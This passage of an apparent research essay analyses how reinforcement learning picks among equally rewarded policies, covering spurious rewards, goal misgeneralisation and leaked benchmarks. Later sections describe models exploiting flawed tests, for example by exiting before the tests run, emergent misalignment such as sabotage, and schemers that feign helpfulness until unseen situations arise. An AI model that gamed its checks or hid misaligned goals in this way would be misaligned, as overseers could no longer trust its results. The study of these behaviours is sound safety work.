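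These results don't establish a hard limit. Language models give every possible response some probability, so "beyond the starting model" can only mean too rare to find by sampling. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, there is a 36% chance that 1,024 attempts all fail. Yue and colleagues also tested open models on fairly short tasks, and left open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, a reply by Nvidia researchers, argues that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer interaction with an environment might supply experience that a starting model can't generate alone, as it did for systems that learned to play Go.

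Outside help can raise the limit on what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its starting model at every $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the starting model's. This fits the view that the obstacle is exploration.

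Training on one task can also prevent later training from reaching the best policy for the next task. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports on models trained on mathematics and on following precise instructions, in both orders. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how often a model used response openings it already had, and the opening affected whether the model could find a solution. In one model, training raised the single-attempt score on an instruction-following test by 6.5% but lowered the best score out of 32 attempts by 9.8%. Responses that a later task would reward could become so rare that training on that task hardly ever sampled them.

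The same limits should apply to specification gaming. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the starting policy can already produce, a short run is unlikely to produce an exploit that never appears in thousands of samples from that policy, however well it would score. This is limited reassurance, because pretraining can supply simple exploits and reinforcement learning can build more elaborate ones from them.

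### Which checkpoint to keep

Under the exact gradient, no step makes the policy worse. Sampled training has no such guarantee, and policies often improve, deteriorate and recover during a run, so the trained policy depends partly on which checkpoint someone keeps. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or making a two-legged figure walk. They ran each task with 30 random seeds and used 500 starting situations to estimate the value of every policy along the way.

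They measured how far a run had slipped by comparing the current policy with the best one so far:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{best} - \text{current}}{\text{best} - \min(\text{current},\ \text{mean so far})}$$

If the best policy scored 100, the average so far is 60 and the current policy scores 80, then $\delta$ is 0.5. The median $\delta$ was 0.02 on the easiest task and 0.44 on the walking task. Many programming libraries return the last policy. Testing policies on separate episodes during the run and keeping the one with the best result usually gave a better policy than the last one. This method beat returning the last policy in 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties when runs had slipped only a little, and every time when they had slipped badly.

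Still, the last policy usually scored much closer to the best policy visited than to the worst. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into an early, a middle and a late phase, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. In 20 of them, the last policy's median score was at least three quarters of the way from the worst policy visited to the best. But the best policy visited may be far from the best possible one, and the study didn't include language models.

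Choosing a checkpoint by its reward is a form of selection, like best-of-n sampling. In the three-action example, a developer who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and keeps the one that passes the most tests will pick one from the end of the run, when the agent exploits the flaw. A developer who has people read a sample of the programs could instead keep the checkpoint from step 5,000. The two developers would then deploy agents that behave very differently, even though both agents came from the same run with the same reward function.

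## What decides between policies that earn the same reward

A training environment can have many reward-optimal policies, and reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. In Turner's example, an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Every update that strengthens reaching the goal then also strengthens reaching red objects. Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward.

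Turner argues that training doesn't favour agents that want reward, because an agent that wants the goal earns just as much. By the same reasoning, training doesn't favour the agent that wants the goal over one that wants reward or one that likes red things.

The behaviour that accompanies reward can be quite arbitrary. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on examples in which it reasoned in either English or Chinese. When it reasoned in English, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and in Chinese it did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to B questions only, rewarding the final answer but not the choice of language. The model's use of Chinese on B questions rose from 42% to 97%. On A questions, its use of Chinese also rose, from 40%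 to 95%, while refusals increased and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

### How an algorithm breaks a tie

Suppose the coding agent can solve a problem with recursion or with a loop, and both kinds of program always pass. At first, 6% of its programs use recursion, 4% use a loop, and the other 90% fail. The average reward is 0.10, so both solutions have an advantage of 0.90.

The *replicator equation* of evolutionary theory describes how a population changes when each type grows in proportion to its fitness:

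$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Recursion and loops earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow at the same percentage rate and stay in a 3:2 ratio. The agent ends up using recursion in 60% of its programs and loops in 40%. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the natural policy gradient follows this equation exactly here.

The ordinary softmax gradient behaves differently because it multiplies each advantage by the action's probability. In the first step, the logit for recursion rises by 0.054 times the learning rate and the logit for loops by only 0.036 times. Recursion therefore gains on loops, which makes its next update relatively larger again. With exact gradients and small steps, the agent's programs change like this:

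| Programs that fail | Recursion | Loop | Ratio of recursion to loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 73% | 17% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 91% | 8% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 36 |

Geodesic gives a short proof that the ratio always grows, treating training as continuous. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logits. Leaving out the learning rate, it changes at the rate

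$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - \bar r)$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of recursion and $p_2$ that of loops. The second factor is positive because some programs still fail, and the first is positive as long as recursion is more common. For the ratio to stop growing, recursion would first have to lose its lead. But the ratio grows for as long as recursion leads, so it can never fall back to 1.

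This doesn't yet show that the ratio grows without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues, who published the first proof, leave that question open for the general case, but it can be settled for two tied actions and one that fails. The changes in the three logits always add up to zero, and neither successful action's logit ever falls. Failures can disappear only if the failing action's logit falls without limit, so the sum of the other two must rise without limit. Their proof also shows that $e^{-\theta_2} - e^{-\theta_1}$ stays constant. If both logits rose without limit, this difference would shrink to zero, so the logit for loops must level off while the one for recursion keeps rising. Eventually almost every program is recursive, although recursion never earned more than a loop. The growth slows as failures disappear, because the advantage of both successful actions shrinks too. A run that stops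 at 99% success leaves the ratio at about 12.

Chance in sampling affects which policy wins, as it did when the rewards were unequal. Geodesic also simulated runs in which two tied actions started out equally common. The exact gradient would keep them equal, but different runs ended with different winners. In the coding example, the agent's first successful program is a loop 40% of the time, so a few lucky groups with large steps can make loops more common than recursion. Developers could check for this by repeating the run from the same checkpoint. If some runs end in recursion and others in loops, neither the reward nor the starting frequencies fully explain the result.

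Unlike this example, many habits also appear in programs that fail. Suppose the agent writes long comments in 60% of the programs that pass and 60% of those that fail. Programs with long comments then earn the average reward, so the habit has an average advantage of zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the logit update from the first section to whole behaviours like this one, with a learning constant fitted to one completed run. In that model, a behaviour with no advantage stays at its starting frequency. The report found that starting frequency helped predict behaviours relevant to alignment, but that some changed dramatically during reinforcement learning, and that accounting for their advantage improved the forecast.

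Whether comments stay at 60% in a real network depends on how the network represents them. If one parameter controls comments independently of whether the program is correct, the exact gradient doesn't change it. If the network has separate parameters for correct programs with and without comments, the more common kind becomes even more common, as recursion did. Two networks with identical starting behaviour can therefore end up using comments at different rates, even though programs with and without them earn the same reward.

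A habit can also disappear during training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a language model that wrote Indian languages in their native scripts 93.5% to 99.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, and warns that a convention like this can vanish quickly if no reward covers it. Updates for other behaviour may change parameters the convention depends on, with no reward to correct the change. Or the convention may slightly lower the reward, in which case policies with and without it did not earn the same reward in the first place.

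### Goals that training couldn't tell apart

Researchers can use simple games to study goals that earn the same reward, by moving objects after training. In the best-known case, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent started each level on the left and earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

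In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. For example, an agent trained to get a coin went to the right-hand end of the level instead. Both goals had earned the same reward in every training level. When researchers placed the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often.

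Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to where the two routes divided. The researchers identified eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing their activity they could partly steer the mouse towards other squares. Training seems to have left the network with both of the tied goals, with the layout of the maze determining which one guided the mouse.

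These experiments identified the learned goals after training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict them from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents, each a small image-processing network, to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, others learned a second goal after the first, and some also had a distractor object in the maze that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

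An agent trained only on red crosses can't learn from the reward whether redness or the cross shape matters. In the tests, the agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

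Earlier training could also prevent a new preference from forming. An agent that had learned to seek red diamonds and then trained on red crosses mostly developed a stronger preference for red. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Its old preference for red already led it to the red crosses, so there was little left for the updates to strengthen.

To predict these results, Brown and Young described each agent by ten numbers for how strongly it values different features. They simulated how training would change those numbers, giving each feature its own learning strength and allowing some features to affect others. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, the colour of the walls. The order of these strengths, with crosses above red and red above diamonds, fits the two agents above. In this model,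 training divides the credit for a tied goal roughly according to how easily the network learns each feature.

The model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages was almost as accurate, at 87.1%, so order mattered less overall than it did in some individual cases. The researchers calculated these figures on the same data they used to fit the model, but its error was only slightly higher on training histories they held out. When they left out the outcome in which an agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.0%. They trained each agent with only one random seed and used one type of network, so the particular strengths may not apply elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that people can sometimes predict which of two equally rewarded policies an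 agent will learn, provided they have already measured how similar agents learn.

### Closeness, simplicity and speed

For language models, the tie-breaker with the most direct experimental support is closeness to the starting policy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a low KL divergence from the starting policy. This is because the agent learns from its own responses, which limits how far each update can move its policy. Supervised training on someone else's answers can move a model towards a solution it would hardly ever have produced.

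They tested this partly with a network that had to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, so the network could answer in many different ways with the same accuracy. The further training moved the network from its starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot of an earlier task. The researchers also chose correct answers that would keep the network as close as possible to its starting policy. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that closeness itself protected the old skills. In language models, they found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised training.

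The coding example shows why training only tends towards the policy closest to the starting one and doesn't always reach it. Among policies that never fail, the closest uses recursion 60% of the time and loops 40%, at a distance of 2.30 nats. The natural policy gradient reaches exactly this policy, while the ordinary gradient moves towards pure recursion, which is 2.81 nats away. The ordinary gradient still favours the method the agent already used more often, but it exaggerates that preference.

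Nobody can count the motivations in a starting policy, so closeness to that policy is little help in predicting which ones an agent will end up with. People who forecast motivations often turn to simplicity instead. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a general aim such as getting reward might need fewer parameters than a long list of separate habits, since one aim can produce good behaviour in every context. They also mention a counting argument for scheming: many different long-term goals would lead an agent to score well in training, while far fewer goals would make it a fitness-seeker.

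Counting the goals on the list helps only if training is about equally likely to produce each one. The coding agent could name its variables after any of a million cities, but that doesn't make it likely to name them after cities. The simplicity argument has a similar weakness, because what counts as simple depends on the network. In Brown and Young's mazes, the networks learned crosses much more readily than colour, even though colour might seem simpler because the image has a separate channel for red, while recognising a cross requires comparing several pixels. The experiment doesn't measure simplicity directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a network will most readily learn whatever is easiest to write down.

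Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more exact definition. Most large networks have many settings of their parameters that behave almost identically. The theory measures how much room there is around a solution, meaning how many nearby settings perform nearly as well. A number called the *local learning coefficient*, written $\lambda$, is smaller for solutions with more room. After $n$ observations, a Bayesian learner weighs a solution roughly by

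$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

where $L$ is its average loss. If two solutions have the same loss, the first factor cancels and the one with the smaller $\lambda$ wins. For example, with coefficients of 10 and 12 and 1,000 observations, the simpler solution is favoured by a factor of a million.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends this to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible. The theory predicts that learning will move from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, training proceeded in such steps, with regret falling sharply as the coefficient rose. The coefficient also detected changes when the researchers measured it only on states where the policies had the same regret, which makes it a promising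 way to study ties. However, the theorem is about a Bayesian learner, and a policy-gradient run doesn't have to end up where such a learner would. A grid world also provides little evidence about which motivations are simple for a language model.

Pressure for speed often favours different policies from pressure for simplicity. An agent with a specialised habit can act at once, while one with a general aim has to work out what serves that aim in each case. A schemer must also work out why scoring well now would help it later. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore lists speed as a possible reason to expect narrow habits over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers. An agent could avoid much of this reasoning by relying on quick habits and thinking about its larger aim only when something unusual comes up.

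If developers penalise the agent for every word of reasoning, or stop it at a time limit, the slower policy earns less reward, which breaks the tie. Longer reasoning can also lower the reward by introducing mistakes. If each extra step has a 0.1% chance of ruining the program, ten extra steps lower the expected reward by about 1%. If longer reasoning doesn't lower the reward in either of these ways, an argument that training favours faster policies must give another reason why the network would learn the faster computation. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest considering both simplicity and speed when forecasting which policy training will produce, but they report no experiments that show how much weight to give either.

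### Whether broader training breaks the ties

Someone who thinks pressure predicts the trained policy can reply that these ties are mostly a result of narrow training. In CoinRun, the two goals earn the same reward only because the coin never moves. If the coin moved in 2% of levels, and an agent that always runs to the end missed it in all of those, that agent would earn 0.98 on average instead of 1. Under the natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, even if running to the end started out a thousand times more likely than going for the coin, the two would be equally likely after about 3,500 steps.

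Suppose the goal in Brown and Young's model is a red cross, and the maze also contains a red diamond, which earns nothing. If we ignore how features affect one another, the push towards valuing red is proportional to the chance that the agent reaches neither object, and the push towards valuing crosses is proportional to the chance that it fails to reach the cross. An agent that always reaches one of the objects but sometimes chooses the diamond therefore gets no further push towards red, while its preference for crosses keeps growing.

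More varied training questions can rule out many policies at once. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues gave a language model a mixture of twenty policies, each of which answered three of six question types (A to F) and refused the rest. Ten of the policies answered type A, so training on that type alone would leave ten tied. Adding type D would leave four, and adding type F as well would leave one. The researchers trained on all three types, and the model came to use the remaining policy almost every time. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on those types and fell to zero on the other three.

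Here reward explains very well which policy training selected, but that policy's behaviour on the untrained types is as bad as it could be. None of the twenty policies answered all six types, so training could only select a policy that refused half of them. Removing reward ties in training improves behaviour elsewhere only if the agent already has, or can learn, a policy that behaves well there.

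Training on many tasks may also favour general motivations, as Turner allowed. Mallen and Shlegeris add that an agent's old habits may not cover a new environment. If the agent can still work out what will score well, a motivation such as reward-seeking can guide it straight away, and the updates will strengthen that motivation. They compare this to language models learning general patterns instead of memorising texts. But they also point out that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and a fixed reward model. The agent could then earn the maximum reward with one habit for each kind, however many different problems it had to solve.

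Variation in training also breaks ties in favour of whichever policy earns more reward, which may not be the one the developers intended. For example, writing correct programs and guessing what the tests check earn the same reward on a thousand new coding problems with sound tests, but guessing earns more if a few of those tests are faulty. Broader training therefore makes optimisation pressure a better guide to which policy the agent ends up with, but that policy may be a bad one.

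Training cannot reproduce some of the conditions an agent will meet in use. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with questions labelled by year. Their model began as a mixture of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. The examples used to create the mixture contained these policies in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%. The researchers then trained the model on questions from 2025. The last two policies both answer such questions, so they earned the same reward, and the one that had started out more common produced 81% of responses after training. After further training on questions from 2026, the policy that answered up to 2026 produced 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout. The researchers built this mixture deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often real models divide their behaviour by date.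 But developers can train only on tasks that already exist, so an agent that can recognise new ones could behave differently on them without losing reward.

The same difficulty applies to motives. In a toy model, Geodesic gave an agent an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that succeeded equally often in training but led to different behaviour elsewhere. Success rates rose identically in all the runs, whichever way of thinking was more common at the start, but only the run that began with more aligned thinking behaved well in new situations. More training environments would help if the misaligned agent acted differently in some of them and lost reward as a result. Geodesic suggests that real schemers might do this by accident, because an agent that is only pretending to be helpful may occasionally fail to keep up the pretence. Even rare slips would give a sincerely helpful agent an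 advantage, as long as they reduced the schemer's reward. But a schemer that waits for a situation it could never meet in training wouldn't slip, and no amount of variety in training would separate it from an aligned agent.

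## What changes when the reward is held fixed

If reward explains the trained policy, changing the reward should change that policy, and changing anything else should make little difference. Researchers can test this on language models by varying the reward, the starting policy or the instructions in the prompt.

The share of a result that reward explains can differ from one starting policy to another, so the test won't give one answer for all models. Each update multiplies an action's advantage by its probability, so a higher reward for hard-coding changes almost nothing if the coding agent almost never hard-codes, but a great deal if it hard-codes half the time.

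### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse substitutes. They then tested the models on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Qwen family, solved 49.4% of them before training and improved under every reward:

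| Responses that earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

In the third row, the reward-optimal policy gives wrong answers, so anyone forecasting from it would have predicted a fall in accuracy, but accuracy rose. Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why. The first is that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. The second is that a response had to state a readable answer to match the wrong label, so the reward worked partly like the format reward.

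With the random reward, every policy has the same expected reward of 0.5, so there is no optimisation pressure. The model's accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. This shows that training can change a policy substantially without any pressure towards reward, though it doesn't show a low-reward policy beating a high-reward one. When the chance of reward was zero, every advantage was zero and the model didn't change.

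Replacing the correct reward with a random one reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain by about a quarter, from 29.1 points to 21.4, but removed nearly all of the gain for OLMo. The two OLMo models made significant gains only when the reward depended on correct answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before reinforcement learning, it did so in 65.0% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under the random reward, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. If only this share had changed, the score would have risen by about 10 points, so the habit can't be the whole explanation. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain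 came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" also tested the habit of reasoning in Python directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", before any reinforcement learning, raised its score by 15.0 points, while the same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the requested format stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when only answers without Python could earn the reward. Rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still helped just as much on MATH-500, which suggests that training also brought out other useful habits.

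Models with similar scores can also have different policies. With correct rewards, the use of code rose sharply at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. With random rewards, the use of code stayed high. Someone who compared only the final scores would underestimate how much the reward had affected the policy.

### How noise can move a policy

A random reward gives each response a positive or negative advantage by chance. These advantages cancel out on average, so the expected update in the plain policy gradient is zero. GRPO differs because it usually makes several updates on the same batch of responses and uses clipping, PPO's limit on the size of each change.

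With a limit of 20%, positive and negative advantages for a token (a word or part of a word) cancel on average as long as the token's probability stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the response. If the probability rises above that range, the algorithm ignores positive advantages but still applies negative ones, so the average update lowers it. The average update raises the probability if it falls below the range. For a token that started at 50%, the range is 40% to 60%, and training can move the probability past either end.

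Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this symmetry breaks down for tokens that were already very likely. A token that started at 85% cannot reach the 102% at which the downward push would begin, but it can still fall below 68% and get pushed back up. The same asymmetry applies to any token that started above about 83%, so clipping tends to strengthen tokens the model was already nearly sure to write.

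Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping, either directly or by making only one update per batch so that the limit never applied. Random rewards then produced no robust improvement. Individual runs got better or worse depending on the random seed, much as a trait can spread through a small population by chance in genetic drift. In the first version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised version of February 2026, they attribute the gain to clipping and add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

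In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this. They derive a bound on the bias from clipping and argue that this bias is too weak for the model to learn anything useful from it alone. In their account, clipping makes the model's responses less varied, which doesn't guarantee better performance. This seems right, because concentrating on the most likely answer helps only if that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem in 60% of its attempts. On another problem, it gives the right answer in 30% and the same wrong answer in 50%. If it started giving only its most common answer to each problem, it would always solve the first and never the second.

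Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model. This conflicts with the earlier finding that such gains were mostly confined to Qwen2.5 models. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Given these mixed results, the 21.4-point gain is better evidence that random rewards can improve performance than that they usually do.

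### Leaked test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

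If the model has memorised many answers, random rewards could raise its score by making recall more reliable. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the same model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance, as one would expect from optimisation pressure.

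The arithmetic experiment differs from the MATH-500 experiment in other ways besides leakage. Its correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, which provides more information than rewarding only exact ones. An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose answer is 100 received a reward of about 0.75. Writing Python may also help less with arithmetic than with word problems. The experiment is good evidence that correct rewards were necessary for learning this task, but it doesn't prove that memorised answers caused the whole gain on MATH-500.

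Part of that gain may have come from the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each problem in the standard chat format, which the model hadn't been trained to use. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model got without that format. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could substantially improve the untrained model's score. The 49.4% starting score therefore understates what the model could do before training.

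*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. Its tests use problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which it treats as leaked. A problem that the model solved by switching to code would also be counted as leaked, so the work is more useful for studying how recall might operate than for deciding how much of the improvement was recall.

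Leakage makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement on MATH-500 came from reward. On the new arithmetic problems, nearly all of the improvement came from reward. Shao and colleagues' own results on a 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, fall in between. Correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

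### The same reward from different starting policies

Correct rewards initially increased the use of code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B, its general-purpose relative. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Each model moved towards the method that worked better for it, so the reward explains both changes well once the starting policies are known, but nobody could have predicted the direction from the reward alone.

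Two model families differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one habit. Barzdukas and colleagues avoided this problem by building the habits into a single model. In their experiment with English and Chinese, the model moved towards reasoning in Chinese because the examples had paired the rewarded answers with that language. If the examples had swapped which language went with which question type, the same reward should have led the model to reason in English.

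Geodesic expresses the general point in a formula. Suppose the model's behaviour is a mixture of cognitive patterns, where pattern $k$ has probability $q_k$ and chooses action $a$ in training with probability $P(a \mid k)$. The expected reward is then

$$J = \sum_k q_k R_k, \qquad R_k = \sum_a P(a \mid k)\, r_a$$

Each pattern behaves like a single action whose reward, $R_k$, depends only on what the pattern does in training, not on what it would do elsewhere.

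The hidden difference can be large. Suppose an aligned pattern succeeds 90% of the time everywhere, a misaligned one succeeds 90% of the time in training and 10% elsewhere, and a third succeeds 10% of the time everywhere. If their starting shares are 15%, 5% and 80%, the natural policy gradient produces an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in training and 70% in new situations. If the first two shares are swapped, training looks the same, but the agent succeeds 30% of the time in new situations. Reward accounts for the entire rise in training performance, but the difference in new situations comes from the starting shares.

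Since Barzdukas and colleagues put the policies into their models themselves, Geodesic would like to see examples that arise more naturally. In an ordinary model, policies probably overlap more and depend less on one clear signal such as the language of the reasoning, so the starting mixture might matter less, or its effect might be harder to identify.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute give a somewhat more natural example. In March 2026, they trained models on programming problems and deliberately left three flaws in the test system, one of which let a program pass by exiting before the tests ran. The models were first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the flaws, but the prompts didn't mention the flaws. Both Olmo 3 models learned to exploit the flaws, but neither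 of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models did.

All four models had the same reward, so it can't explain the difference. But their starting policies differed in several ways. The Olmo models came straight from pretraining, while OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models further. When the prompts also described the flaws, all four models learned to exploit them. This fits the point that a short run mostly strengthens behaviour the agent already samples, because describing the flaws in the prompt makes a model much more likely to try exploiting them.

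GPT-OSS models do engage in specification gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that they exploited flaws in tasks in about 25% of cases when the prompt didn't ask them to, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen models. Qwen had also been slow to learn to exploit flaws during reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI speculates that the two findings are related. A model's tendency to exploit flaws evidently depends on the task and the prompt as well as on the model family.

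### The same reward under different instructions

An experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made instructions central to this debate. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on exploitable coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training. According to summaries by Golechha and colleagues and later researchers, models that learned to exploit the tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to a much wider range of it.

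One effective remedy, known as *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that exploiting flaws was acceptable. The model could still earn reward by exploiting them, but it no longer generalised to other misbehaviour in the same way. If the learned exploits and the reward are much the same with or without this prompt, reward for exploiting flaws can't by itself explain the wider misbehaviour.

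*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that this happens because a motivation to follow instructions is more likely to survive training when the instructions match what the reward favours. Suppose the coding agent earns 0.8 on average for an honest attempt and 1 for an exploit. If the prompt forbids exploits, an agent that follows instructions earns 0.8 and one that ignores them earns 1, so updates favour ignoring them. If the prompt asks for exploits, both agents earn 1, so ignoring instructions brings no extra reward.

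This complicates the fixed-reward test. The reward function is the same under both prompts, but the reward each motivation earns differs between them. Someone who believes that pressure predicts the policy could therefore count the Anthropic result as support, but they would have to calculate pressure from the reward function and the instructions together. From the reward function alone, they could predict only that the agent will learn the exploit.

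Another possible reason is that the prompt changes which associations the exploit has for the model. If the prompt forbids the exploit, the model repeatedly does something it has learned to associate with wrongdoing, and it may generalise from this to a bad character. If the prompt permits it, the same program is just a way of doing what the user allows. This explanation depends on associations from earlier training, so it predicts that the effect will vary between models. The two explanations could both be true, and the Anthropic comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

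Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. In one version, the prompt described the three flaws and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. The researchers then trained one Olmo model under six prompts, ranging from a request to exploit the flaws to a statement that doing so was misaligned. The model learned the exploit every time, soonest when the prompt asked for it and latest when the prompt prohibited it. For this narrow behaviour, reward explains the outcome well, and the instructions mainly changed how long the model took to learn it.

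The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs that learned from documents, misaligned behaviour averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across all the tests. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in their random seed scored 65% and 39% on it, so someone comparing two prompts with one run each could easily mistake chance for an effect of the prompt.

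Exposure to the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's experiment. To isolate the effect of gaming, Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the flaws repaired. The smaller Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned, so it is less certain how much of its final score came from rewarded exploits.

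Golechha and colleagues didn't clearly reproduce the benefit of permission with the six prompts. They report that misalignment on two of the tests was highest with "inoculation prompts". If that term means the permissive prompts, this would be the opposite of Anthropic's finding, but they also use it for all six. They describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. They ran each prompt once, with a KL penalty that their later experiments suggested might reduce emergent misalignment.

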